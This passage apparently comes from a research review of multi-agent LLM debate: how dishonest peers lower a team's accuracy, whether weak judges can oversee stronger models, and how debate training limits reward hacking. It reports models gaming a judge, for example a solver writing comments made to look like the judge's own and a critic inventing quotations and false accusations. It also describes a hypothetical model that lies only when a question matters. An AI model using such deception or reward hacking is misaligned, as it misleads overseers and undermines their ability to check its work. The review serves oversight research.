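A weaker dishonest peer can still lower a stronger model's accuracy if the discussion goes on long enough. On the MuSiQue questions, a dishonest Qwen-7B made no clear difference to Gemma-3-12B after one exchange, but after four exchanges Gemma was 4.5 points less accurate than in a team of its own copies. A dishonest copy of Gemma lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points. Stopping after one exchange limits this damage and keeps most of the benefit of honest discussion.

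All these dishonest peers defended a false answer to every question, and their errors on mathematics problems were fairly easy to check. In a small test with GPT-4.1, making the false argument more elaborate had no consistent effect. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, specific wrong arguments persuaded models more often than bare answers did. Neither study by Nilayam and colleagues tested a model that answers honestly most of the time and lies only when a question matters. Such a model would build up a good record, and most methods of weighting members would therefore give it more influence.

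### One capable dissenter against a correct majority

A dishonest model may also have to persuade a decision-maker that hears from several honest ones. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one model the opinions of five peers and had it make the final decision. The number of peers defending a false answer ranged from zero to five. The questions came from a test of social bias, a test of choosing the right software tool, and MMLU-Pro.

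Most of the deciding models withstood one or two dishonest peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five peers were dishonest. When all five were, Gemma-3-12B scored below 10%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini showed the same pattern, so being able to think at length before answering did not prevent the drop.

Dishonest peers did more damage when they were more capable. Three dishonest peers of the same size lowered the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and three peers twice as large lowered it further. The larger Qwen model also did better when its dishonest peers were smaller. But three out of five is already a majority, so this comparison can't show whether ability can outweigh a numerical majority.

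The evidence that a stronger model's wrong answer can outweigh a correct majority is a single example. A Qwen-7B model was shown four right answers from copies of itself and one wrong answer from Qwen-14B, and it chose the wrong one. The question was about gender bias and could be answered from its own text. The model's stated reason was that Qwen-14B's argument was more sophisticated. Ko and colleagues regard this as confirmation that a peer's ability can outweigh a majority. The example shows that this can happen, but the averages suggest that it is unusual, and a model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of what caused it.

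Their experiment on argument length gives a better idea of what one persuasive dissenter can do. When a single dishonest peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen-7B's accuracy on the bias questions fell by another three or four points. Qwen-14B lost about ten points on the questions whose text contained the answer, and almost nothing on those where the right answer was that nobody could know.

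The experiment probably overstates how easily a dissenter would sway a member of a deliberating team. The deciding model had given no answer of its own and was instructed to choose one based on the other agents' responses, without explaining its choice. The experiments on peer influence showed that models are much harder to sway when they can see their own earlier answer and reasons.

### Honest teammates as protection

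A strong outside model can also protect a team that already has a dishonest member. Nilayam and colleagues made one of three copies of a model dishonest, and then replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest GPT-OSS. They looked at questions that every honest member had answered correctly at round 0 and counted how often at least one of them ended up wrong:

| Model and test | No dishonest member | One dishonest copy | One dishonest copy and an honest GPT-OSS |
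|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, hard MATH | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard MATH | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench (university science) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Unlike in the earlier comparison, the honest members here include GPT-OSS. The fall from 30.8% to 6.1% therefore overstates how much safer the remaining Llama became, because part of it comes from GPT-OSS, a stronger model, replacing a Llama that might have given in.

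A simple bound shows that some of the protection was real. If at least one of two Llamas lost its answer on 30.8% of the questions, each lost its answer on at least 15.4% on average. With GPT-OSS on the team, the one remaining honest Llama lost its answer on at most 6.1%. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but probably not enough to explain the gap. For GPT-4.1 on the MATH problems, the same calculation is inconclusive, because the lower bound with two Llamas is 4.6% and the upper bound with GPT-4.1 on the team is 5.4%.

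GPT-4.1 hardly needed protection there, since it finished with the same number of right answers whether or not one copy was dishonest. The dishonest copy led GPT-4.1 to wrong answers on some questions but kept it from changing a right answer to a wrong one on equally many others.

The later study measured an honest receiver separately, on the MuSiQue questions. In the only run of this kind, adding an honest Qwen-7B to a team with a dishonest Gemma raised the honest Gemma's accuracy by 5.0 points after one exchange (95% interval 1.0 to 9.2). The benefit had disappeared by the last round, when the estimated effect was −3.0 points (interval −8.4 to 2.5). Qwen is weaker than Gemma on this test, so a stronger honest teammate might have helped for longer.

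Pappu and colleagues found that teams' tendency to compromise kept them from making full use of an expert but also made them more resistant to a saboteur. Both effects follow from limiting each member's influence, so a rule that makes a team defer to its strongest member would remove the protection along with the compromise.

### A weak judge between two advocates

In the older kind of debate, from AI safety research, the weaker party judges. Researchers hope that people could use such debates to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight. The judge should find it easier to resist a false argument when an equally capable opponent can expose it.

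Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, results were mixed.

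*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life", in three short turns each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the subject.

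Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not help; accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. In two further groups, which read a debate before discussing it, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither increase was significant on its own, but they make it less likely that the main result was a fluke. The size of the effect is still uncertain. The percentages for the main result fit a group of 92 people, of whom 15 more were right afterwards than before. That group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again would have improved its score.

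The models' results varied. These are for judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

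The contrast with people is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because most of these models were right on at least 85% of the questions before the debate and had little to gain. Carro and colleagues also ran tests in which the models' instructions contained a true or a false general belief, which lowered initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by almost ten points and GPT-4o's by seven, but barely affected the other three leading models. A model that keeps a false belief in this test may only be following its instructions. Still, none of the three small open models, the judges most clearly weaker than the debaters, gained significantly in any version.

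When the judges talked afterwards, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 58.3% to 64.3% among seven judges drawn from several models. In the panels of copies, correct minorities switched to the wrong answer more often than mistaken minorities switched to the right one. The reverse was true in the mixed panels. The mixed judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not fully explain their improvement.

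### When a critic helps

Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to the false side, whereas Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let both debaters argue for what they believed. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of that model, as critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

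They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. If 60% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added mathematics problems. The table gives the macro-F1 for what the judge had in front of it:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defense | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
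|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
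| Math | GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues found that full debate helped the judge in five of the eight cases when compared with hearing only a defense from the solution's author, and clearly helped in four when compared with seeing only the solution. For GPT-OSS on the mathematics problems, debate only undid the harm caused by the author's one-sided defense.

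In the original five experiments on code and logic, the pairs that gained were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems than its smaller judge but was no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Its judge also checked less once it had a critique to read. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The same thing happened with the weakest Qwen judge. Since both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two, the experiments can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis.

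Even the successful judges added little of their own. They scored within three points of the critic, as if they had adopted its opinion, and they adopted its mistakes too. In the code experiments, Qwen3.5-35B's rate of correct recognition was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, though the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, which may explain part of the gap. This is the same pattern as in transfer, with the judge as the receiver. The format works because the critic is honest, and a researcher commenting on the results objected that without opposed interests it is a grading aid rather than a debate.

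Cooperation may suit weak judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and present the outcome to a judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. However, if one adviser gives in to a persuasive falsehood, as deliberating models often do, a judge that relies on the agreed answer may accept it too.

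### Training with a weak judge

A model rewarded according to a judge's verdicts may learn to please the judge instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents it. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model learned to play both solver and critic. The solver earned a reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic earned one when the judge rejected that answer.

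Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, for instance by writing comments made to look like the judge's own. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy stayed at its peak as training continued.

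Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Accuracy held up best when the solver could reply to the critic, less well with a critic but no reply, and worst with no critic. The reply had not helped under the normal judge, but under the weakened judge it made the solver nearly as accurate as the one trained with a critic under the normal judge.

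Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals either, but their critics had no reason to mislead. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic under the weakened judge learned to invent quotations from the solution and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. A reply is much more useful when the critic's claims may be false, which probably explains why the two studies differ. The solver's replies were poorly argued, relying on capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had both sides.

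Another experiment trained players that had been prompted to mislead. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training. This made the judge less reliable, but the solver still became about as accurate as with an ordinary critic. These were mild tests, since a prompt is easier to override than a dishonest habit learned in earlier training.

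The benefit also depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect that, without a restraint of this kind, training with debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge.
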